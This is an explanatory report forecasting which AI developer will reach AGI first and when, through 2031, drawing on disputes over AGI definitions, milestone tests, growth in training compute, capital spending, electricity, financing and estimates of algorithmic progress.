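# Who will reach AGI first, and when: forecasts to 2031 from compute, algorithms and model progress

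## What it means to reach AGI first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. This includes programming, legal drafting, mathematics, planning and scientific research, but not physical labour. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes AGI as a concrete next-decade target for many of the largest AI organisations. Forecasters try to predict which of these organisations will reach it first, and when. A forecast made in December 2026 for "the next three to five years" concerns what will exist by December 2029 and by December 2031.

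The contenders are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* compares four of them: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT) and xAI (Grok). Meta also trains large models in the United States, and companies that do so in China include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

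To say who will reach AGI first, and when, a forecaster has to make four choices: which test to use for AGI, whether a model counts before its developer releases it, whether the winner is a company or a country, and whether to assume that nobody slows down on purpose. Two people who expect exactly the same events can give different answers if they make these choices differently.

### The 2026 dispute over whether AGI already exists

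In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman "I think we've achieved AGI". Fridman's test was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, and Huang added that the company need not stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) reported that few AI researchers accept this test. One lucky app might be enough to pass it, and Huang himself put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building a company like Nvidia at "zero percent", according to Financial Express' *NVIDIA boss Jensen Huang proclaims humans have already 'achieved AGI'*.

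The claim returned on 3 September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results but didn't mention AGI. Three days later Huang wrote on X, without hedging, "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes his commercial interest. Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra, and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. That doesn't make him wrong, but he gave no definition of AGI or test for it, so nobody can check his claim.

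Astra's most striking result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out alone. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features and 62.7% in the foundation's neutral setup, but in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize declines to call it AGI by that definition. With the memory features, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it does seem to learn efficiently within these games. But the results don't show that it can acquire any skill a human can, because the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and most work has neither. The foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, wrote, "We lack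 evidence to call this AGI yet".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of companies' claims about language models, expressed much the same view on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found the model impressive but denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a response to an essay in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus point out that the term originally meant robust competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones. They argue that people who declare AGI on the basis of benchmarks have changed its meaning.

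The market research firm Forrester makes the opposite complaint, that independent critics keep raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. In August 2025 it set three criteria: a system should learn new skills, collaborate with people and machines, and build its own software tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra meets the first of the firm's four stages of AGI. Setting the criteria a year ahead is better practice than Huang's, but Forrester's first stage is far short of matching skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. A stage-one system works within a specific domain under close supervision, and Forrester concedes that Astra loses what it has learned when a session ends.

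On Huang's word, then, the race ended in September 2026 and OpenAI won it. By ARC Prize's definition it is still open.

### Tests precise enough to forecast

For this reason, the AI Futures Project, which models AI timelines, has mostly stopped using the term AGI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a series of milestones instead, three of which recur in the forecasts of late 2026.

The Automated Coder (AC) is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. AI research also requires choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, a skill that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has this skill too. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the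 best human researchers in the world and no AI.

Both milestones concern a single field, so a SAR might be mediocre at tax law. The AI Futures Project defines Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as AI that equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. TED-AI comes closest to AGI in the ordinary sense, but is slightly more demanding because it must match the best people rather than merely skilled ones.

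The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks a standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters to predict the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Its definition, given in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requires the system to be on sale and affordable.

| Test | What the system must do | Limit on compute or cost | Can an unreleased model pass? |
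|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Match the output of an AI project's human coders working without AI | 5% of the project's compute | Yes |
| SAR | Qualify as an AC, and match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher | 1% of the company's compute for the research part | Yes |
| TED-AI | Be able to automate 95% of US remote jobs, given a large technology company's resources and three months' preparation | Any tenth of those jobs on half of the US's AI-relevant compute | Yes |
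| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | At most five times the cost of human labour | No |

TED-AI sets a higher standard of quality than the institute's definition, which is stricter on breadth, price and release. An AI that outclassed every expert but ran at enormous cost in one company's data centre would be a TED-AI, but the institute's panel would not count it as AGI until the company sold it and the price came down.

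Forecasts that look contradictory may be partly compatible for this reason. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027, while the institute's median expert puts AGI at 2050. Definitions cannot explain the whole gap, because Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, and two decades would be a very long time for such a system to become cheaper and reach the market. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), finds the same mixture of differing definitions and real disagreement across the field. Some forecasters date a technical capability, others its deployment, and others the transformation of society. One survey of AI researchers produced a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But people with similar training, working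 in the same organisation with the same data, also disagree widely.

The choice of test can affect who reaches AGI first as well as when. A developer whose models excel at code might reach AC first, while a rival with broader models reaches TED-AI first. The institute's price limit would favour the developer that can run its models most cheaply.

### Unreleased models, countries and slowdowns

Companies test models before selling them, and sometimes never sell them. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so a successor to its public flagship existed that customers could not use. With AC and SAR, the gap between a company's internal and public models could matter a great deal, because a company with an automated researcher has an obvious reason to use it on its own next model before offering it to competitors. If one developer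 reaches SAR in March and keeps quiet, and a second reaches it in June and announces it in July, the second will be first in public, and outsiders may not learn the true order for some time.

Counting by country rather than by company changes the odds. If, to use invented figures, four American developers each had a 20% chance of being first and the rest of the world had the remaining 20%, the United States would have an 80% chance even though no single company had more than 20%. A company could also be well ahead of its domestic rivals but barely ahead of China. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model.

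Lifland and colleagues attach a condition to their 2027 date: "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", meaning a pause or speed limit that companies or governments choose. A reader who wants the chance of AGI by 2029 in the actual world has to put the slowdown back in:

P(AGI by 2029) = P(AGI by 2029 | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(AGI by 2029 | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

In another example with invented figures, a forecaster puts the chance at 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Her unconditional forecast is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 48%. This is twelve points lower than her forecast assuming no slowdown, though both reflect the same view of the technology.

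It is hard to judge how much weight to give the slowdown. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all endorsed an essay that called for slower progress, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. International Business Times observes that in the first week of October the companies were launching products as before. A slowdown would also affect who reaches AGI first, because a pause that binds only some developers gives the others time to catch up.

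The Forecasting Research Institute's headline date of 2050 rests on a different condition, that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the medians gives unconditional chances of roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls between those years.

### Compute, algorithms and measures of capability

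Most quantitative forecasts begin with compute, the calculation used to make and run a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

Training compute is the computation a developer uses to produce one finished model. According to Fortune (2026), Huang credited Astra to more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, although an earlier post, since deleted, gave 300,000. If 100,000 chips each performed 10^15 useful operations per second for 100 days, training would take about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The speed and duration are illustrative assumptions, and OpenAI's real figure may be quite different.

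R&D compute is broader than training compute. If a developer trains a small model forty times to find the best settings, then uses them for one large run, all forty-one runs count as R&D compute, but only the last counts as training compute for the finished model. Inference compute is the compute used to run the model after training. One pass of Astra through ARC-AGI-3 in the neutral setup cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize. A developer has to divide its chips among these uses. The compute and cost limits in the table above apply mainly to inference.

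Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. The classic example is AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that set a new standard for recognising objects in photographs. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to match its performance has since fallen by a factor of about three per year. At that rate, a result that takes 81 units of compute today would take one unit in four years.

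Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. A developer that uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP with algorithms three times as efficient as the base year's has the same effective compute as one that uses 9 × 10^26 FLOP with base-year algorithms. A company with fewer chips can therefore match a competitor if its researchers develop more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues apply the same multiplication to the growth of the industry's whole stock of hardware. They estimate that each year compute per dollar improves about 1.5 times, spending grows 2.5 times and algorithms improve 3 times, so effective compute grows 11.25 times. They round this down to 10 and warn that each factor is uncertain.

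Effective compute measures what goes into a model, while two other measures describe what it can do. The first is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The nonprofit METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The model may take far less time than a person to do the same tasks, and its horizon on software tasks doesn't directly show how well it does other kinds of work.

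The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. One benchmark cannot cover a long period, because early models score near zero on a hard test and later models score near 100% on an easy one. Suppose an old model took only the easy test, a new model took only the hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's results show how much harder the hard test is, which puts the old and new models on one scale. The general technique is called benchmark stitching, and Genewein and colleagues consider it a sound basis for extrapolation.

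Neither scale has a threshold for AGI, so a forecaster who extends a trend line to 2029 still has to decide which value would be enough. The candidate values can be very far apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the AI Futures Project's model, is unsure whether full automation of coding corresponds to an 80% horizon of one month or of a hundred years.

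## How fast compute is growing, and whether it can continue to 2031

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year. Estimates over longer periods are a little lower. Epoch AI finds that compute for AI models in general has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Genewein and colleagues use about fourfold a year for the largest runs of the past decade.

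When a developer discloses a model's size, researchers estimate its training compute by counting about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a fragment of text) in the training data. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. When the developer keeps the size secret, researchers multiply the number of chips by their speed and the training time, as in the Astra example above.

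Both methods need facts that companies now rarely publish. As of September 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records was still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1,600 times GPT-3's total, or a little over fourfold growth a year. Nobody appears to have published a documented estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, so applying the fivefold-a-year trend to 2026 is already extrapolation. If that trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Informal guesses are nearer to 10^27, but they rely on assumed model sizes.

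### What fivefold growth would cost

Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year, and that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplied together these give 5.2, close to the growth in training compute. Part of the higher cost comes from longer runs, because a developer that keeps the same chips busy for twice as long pays about twice as much. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, which leaves a factor of 2.5 for spending per month of training:

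2.5 (spending per month) × 1.4 (length of run) × 1.49 (performance per dollar) ≈ 5.2

The three factors cover slightly different periods. The last, performance per dollar, barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new purchases.

If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it will be 125 times as large after three years and 3,125 times as large after five. If performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate, a dollar will buy 3.3 times as much compute after three years and 7.3 times as much after five. The largest run would then cost 38 times as much in December 2029 as in December 2026, and 426 times as much in December 2031. The table shows the same calculation for slower growth rates, each of which matches a recent trend.

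| Growth per year | Where this rate has occurred | Compute after 3 years | Compute after 5 years | Cost of the run after 3 years | Cost of the run after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | Largest training runs since 2020 | 125× | 3,125× | 38× | 426× |
| 4× | OpenAI's total compute in 2024 and 2025 | 64× | 1,024× | 19× | 139× |
| 3× | The world's stock of AI chips in 2025 | 27× | 243× | 8× | 33× |
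| 2.5× | New AI chips sold per quarter since 2024 | 16× | 98× | 5× | 13× |

Suppose the largest training run of 2026 cost $500 million (an invented figure). At fivefold growth, the largest run of 2031 would cost about $213 billion, nearly as much as Amazon expects to spend on capital projects in 2026. At threefold growth, it would cost about $17 billion, which a large technology company could afford today.

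### Capital spending and the supply of chips

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of the world's AI hardware. Their combined capital expenditure (capex) was about $410 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the plans for 2026 that they have given investors. These totaled at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion at the end of October. In the third quarter of 2026, the companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

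Only part of this money buys AI chips. Amazon's total includes spending on its retail business, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the money also goes to data-centre leases and power contracts for later years.

A more direct measure is the chips' total computing power, usually expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Higher spending and better chips explain nearly all of the growth since 2024. The largest cloud companies have raised capex by about 70% a year and chips have improved by about 49% a year, which together multiply computing power by about 2.5.

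OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the industry's, and Anthropic's probably has too, by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. The rest ran other companies' language models, recommender systems, image generators and much else.

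Leading AI developers can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows, but not for very long. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry does. If four or five developers grow this quickly, they reach that limit sooner.

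To maintain fourfold growth from then on, the industry would have to more than double its capex every year, even after allowing for better chips. Even exact doubling from Epoch AI's starting figure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 would bring capex to $16 trillion in 2031, roughly 15% of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically. The argument is strong because it doesn't assume a particular shortage, but it depends on Epoch AI's tentative estimates of each developer's share.

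Shortages may slow growth earlier. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with the model's weights. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. That rise could reflect either scarcity or more memory per chip. The hourly price of renting a chip is better evidence of a shortage, and it rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold.

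Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The third-quarter shipments were equivalent to 2 million H100s, about an eighth of all the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. One quarter at one supplier doesn't establish a trend, but it is a reason to doubt that memory or chip production has already reached its limit.

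### Electricity and construction

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, enough to supply about 1.5 million American homes. Power tripled each year while computing capacity quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt. At the end of 2025, the AI chips in operation worldwide were equivalent to 16 million H100s. If they all needed as much power per unit of computing capacity as OpenAI's, they would have required about 18 GW.

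Power cannot keep tripling every year for many years. At that rate, OpenAI alone would go from 1.9 GW in 2025 to about 154 GW by the end of 2029, roughly what all the homes in the United States use. Epoch AI reports that an internal OpenAI forecast has slower growth, to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, the company's power would multiply by about 2.5 each year.

Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so a site due to open in December 2029 can still start construction in late 2027. The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by xAI (now part of SpaceX), with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The computing power of the largest site would then grow slightly more than twofold a year, well short of fivefold.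 To grow its largest training run faster than that, a developer would have to use a greater share of a site, train for longer, or spread the run over several sites.

Companies already build on many sites at once. Anthropic's expansion, for example, includes five projects of 168 to 430 MW each, which total 1.43 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). A suitable site needs land, a large grid connection, permits and equipment, and different developers already control such sites in different places. Using many sites avoids the local limits but not the delays. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI* (Chittum, 2026) reports these delays, along with a remark by Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, that demand still exceeded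 supply. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) names energy as one of the bottlenecks that could slow or flatten AI progress before 2030. The delays so far look more like late projects than an industry-wide shortage of electricity, though the evidence is thin.

### Whether lenders will keep paying

Until recently the big technology companies could pay for data centres out of their profits, but that is ending. Free cash flow is the money a company has left after running costs and capex. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

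The big technology companies have turned to borrowing. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the biggest cloud companies' capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. Investors are nervous. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, although slow growth in its search business also worried them.

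AI developers have much less cash than these companies, so their ability to borrow is a better test. Epoch AI traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for Google's TPU systems. Lenders put this money into a company that exists only for the deal. It buys the equipment, leases it to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the equipment sold, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

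The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee, and its lenders are repaid last. They receive 8.5% interest for taking that risk, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe the deal as the first in a platform for more than 20 GW of equipment through 2028.

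That conclusion seems right for 2027 but less secure for 2029 or 2031. Most of the lenders relied on Broadcom or Google to absorb losses, and Google's free cash flow has since turned negative. The sums are also about to become much larger. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, by Epoch AI's estimate, so 20 GW would cost about $760 billion, fifteen times the debt in Anthropic's case. Lenders may well provide that much if AI revenue keeps growing as it did in early 2026, but if growth falters, they can withdraw much faster than a power company can cancel a grid connection.

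### How long a training run can last

Developers have increased training compute partly by making runs longer, since doubling a run's length doubles its compute without any extra chips. But chips and algorithms improve during a run. Past a certain length, a competitor that starts later with better chips and algorithms will finish at about the same time with a better model. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

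The length of training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from about 5 to 3.6 times a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs, while the 1.4 rate implies closer to a fifth. The slowdown would be noticeable in either case, but developers can offset it by using more chips per run, and most have plenty of chips in use for other work.

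### Why the largest run is a poor summary

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on post-training. OpenAI did not lack chips, since its total compute roughly quadrupled that year.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training reinforces whatever led to success. In 2025, a dollar of compute spent on post-training apparently improved OpenAI's models more than a dollar spent on a larger pretraining run. The size of the company's largest run was therefore a misleading measure of its progress, since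 it would have suggested that the company was going backwards.

Final training runs, including both pretraining and post-training, also use a small share of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs for its released models. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data and basic research. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. On these figures, final runs made up about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending.

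Experiments can matter more than model size. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers need experiments to find the right algorithms before they commit to a long and costly training run. xAI may have committed to Grok 4 too early. At the time, xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

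A developer that devotes 7% of its compute to final training runs could make its largest run several times bigger in a year without buying any chips, by cutting back on other uses. The largest run could therefore keep getting bigger after growth in the chip supply slows, or stop getting bigger while the supply is growing quickly. Total compute is a better guide to a developer's resources, if forecasters also know how much of it goes to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. If demand for tokens is growing tenfold a year, developers will be under pressure to move still more chips from research to serving paying customers.

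Counting operations also understates the growth in inference capacity. Running an AI agent, a model that works through a long task in many steps, depends heavily on memory and connections between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This faster growth affects research as well as sales if developers use agents to run their experiments.

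### When growth is likely to slow

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The limit on the length of runs fits that date, but other evidence suggests that the slowdown will come somewhat later. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts OpenAI's own projections of its spending to 2030 into FLOP, assuming that hardware keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. The resulting curve stays close to the past trend until about 2028 and then flattens.

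Companies have since raised their plans. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In November 2026 Epoch AI still found compute spending growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" on capex in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four big spenders will probably spend a combined $1 trillion, unless the industry deliberately slows down. These plans are good evidence of spending in 2027, because much of the construction is already under way, but weaker evidence for 2029 and almost no evidence for 2031.

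Genewein and colleagues think the past decade's pace might continue without major blockers until at least the end of this decade. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, current trends also appear set to continue through 2030. But Epoch's newsletter on frontier developers' share of compute concludes that growth at the recent rate is unsustainable unless the economy changes fundamentally. The newsletter's argument is stronger because it works out where the chips and the money would have to come from. It does not predict that progress will stop. Even if capex stayed flat, the world's stock of chips would keep growing for years, and the chips would keep improving.

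Suppose a leading developer's compute grows fourfold in 2027 and again in 2028, then only doubles each year. By December 2029 the developer would have 32 times its present compute, about a factor of four less than the 125 times it would have with fivefold annual growth. By December 2031 it would have 128 times rather than 3,125 times, a gap of about a factor of 24. A forecast for 2031 therefore depends far more on whether the build-out continues than a forecast for 2029 does. How long this slowdown would delay AGI depends on how much algorithmic progress and automated research can make up for the missing chips.

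## How fast algorithms and data improve, and why the estimates disagree

If the supply of chips grows more slowly after 2028, better algorithms could make up part of the shortfall, but it is hard to say how much. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, reports published estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Over three years, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold at the low rate and 216,000-fold at the high rate.

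Researchers measure the rate of progress by finding the least training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability at successive dates. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compares two of Alibaba's models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on benchmarks. That is equivalent to a saving of about fortyfold a year. But Alibaba saved training compute partly by using more inference compute. The newer model writes out long reasoning before it answers, which makes it more expensive to run despite its smaller size.

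### From AlexNet to language models

Researchers first used this method on image recognition. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. That is well below the threefold rate that Genewein and colleagues give for the same performance. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends heavily on the chosen threshold. Early models can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. But they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, in which case algorithms seem to explain nearly everything.

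For language models, the usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They began with a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's error to its size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. To represent better algorithms, Ho and his co-authors made each parameter and each token count for more every year, as if a 2023 model were larger and had been trained on more text. They fitted the equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months. That is a reduction of about 2.7-fold a year, which most later writers round to three. The 95% interval, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to about two- to sixfold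 a year, the range given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Even that range now looks too narrow. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, reported in 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that updated data leave the central estimate at threefold but widen the interval to between 1.5- and 64-fold. Ho also concedes that the method is flawed because it assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the method cannot separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower for this reason.

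Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid that problem. They replaced prediction error with the stitched capability score that underlies the ECI, using 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then related capability to compute by a simple equation:

C = k log F + b

In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. The slope k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute adds. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. Ho and colleagues found Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, so the compute needed falls about sixfold a year.

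The weak point is k. Estimating it requires groups of models that differ in size but share a training method, and the paper had only three such groups, all from Meta's Llama series, with twelve models in total. The Llama 2 models imply fourfold progress a year and the Llama 3.1 models imply twentyfold. The paper treats the Llama 3.1 result as suspect but gives no strong reason to exclude it, so its full range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year. Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. If the true k were half the estimate, sixfold a year would become about 34-fold.

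### Why catching up is faster than leading

Scher estimates catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after someone first reaches it. This differs from frontier progress, which is how much more capable the best models become, with a given amount of compute, because of better algorithms.

Scher set thresholds at scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he drew a line through the models that set successive records between 2023 and 2025 for reaching it with the least compute. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the thresholds he trusts most shows a fall of almost 60-fold a year. Taking other research into account, Scher expects a fall of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

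The individual lines are very noisy. At a score of 45, the required compute appears to fall 30,000-fold a year, but at 50 it only halves. Ho gives the similar example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, algorithms would improve 244 million-fold (5^12) in a year, which nobody believes. The gap was so large because xAI had used a lot of compute for Grok 4. A critic of Scher's post suspected that inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B had produced the whole result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average dropped to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16. The median is therefore the better figure, though it probably still overstates real progress, because later developers can train their models specifically for the benchmarks.

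Catching up is faster partly because a follower can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the original model's capability with 3% of its training compute. Estimates usually count only the small model's compute and leave out the compute the leader used to train the large one. A follower also knows that the capability is possible, and may know roughly how the leader achieved it.

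If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute will need about 25 months to match the leader's current model. It will need ten months if the requirement falls 16-fold a year, and less than seven if it falls 60-fold. Such rapid declines help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute.

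A fast follower can remain second indefinitely, because the leader keeps improving its models during those ten months and nobody can distil a model that doesn't exist yet. Catch-up progress mainly affects how long the winner would have AGI to itself. To overtake the leader, a rival needs more compute or better algorithms at the frontier.

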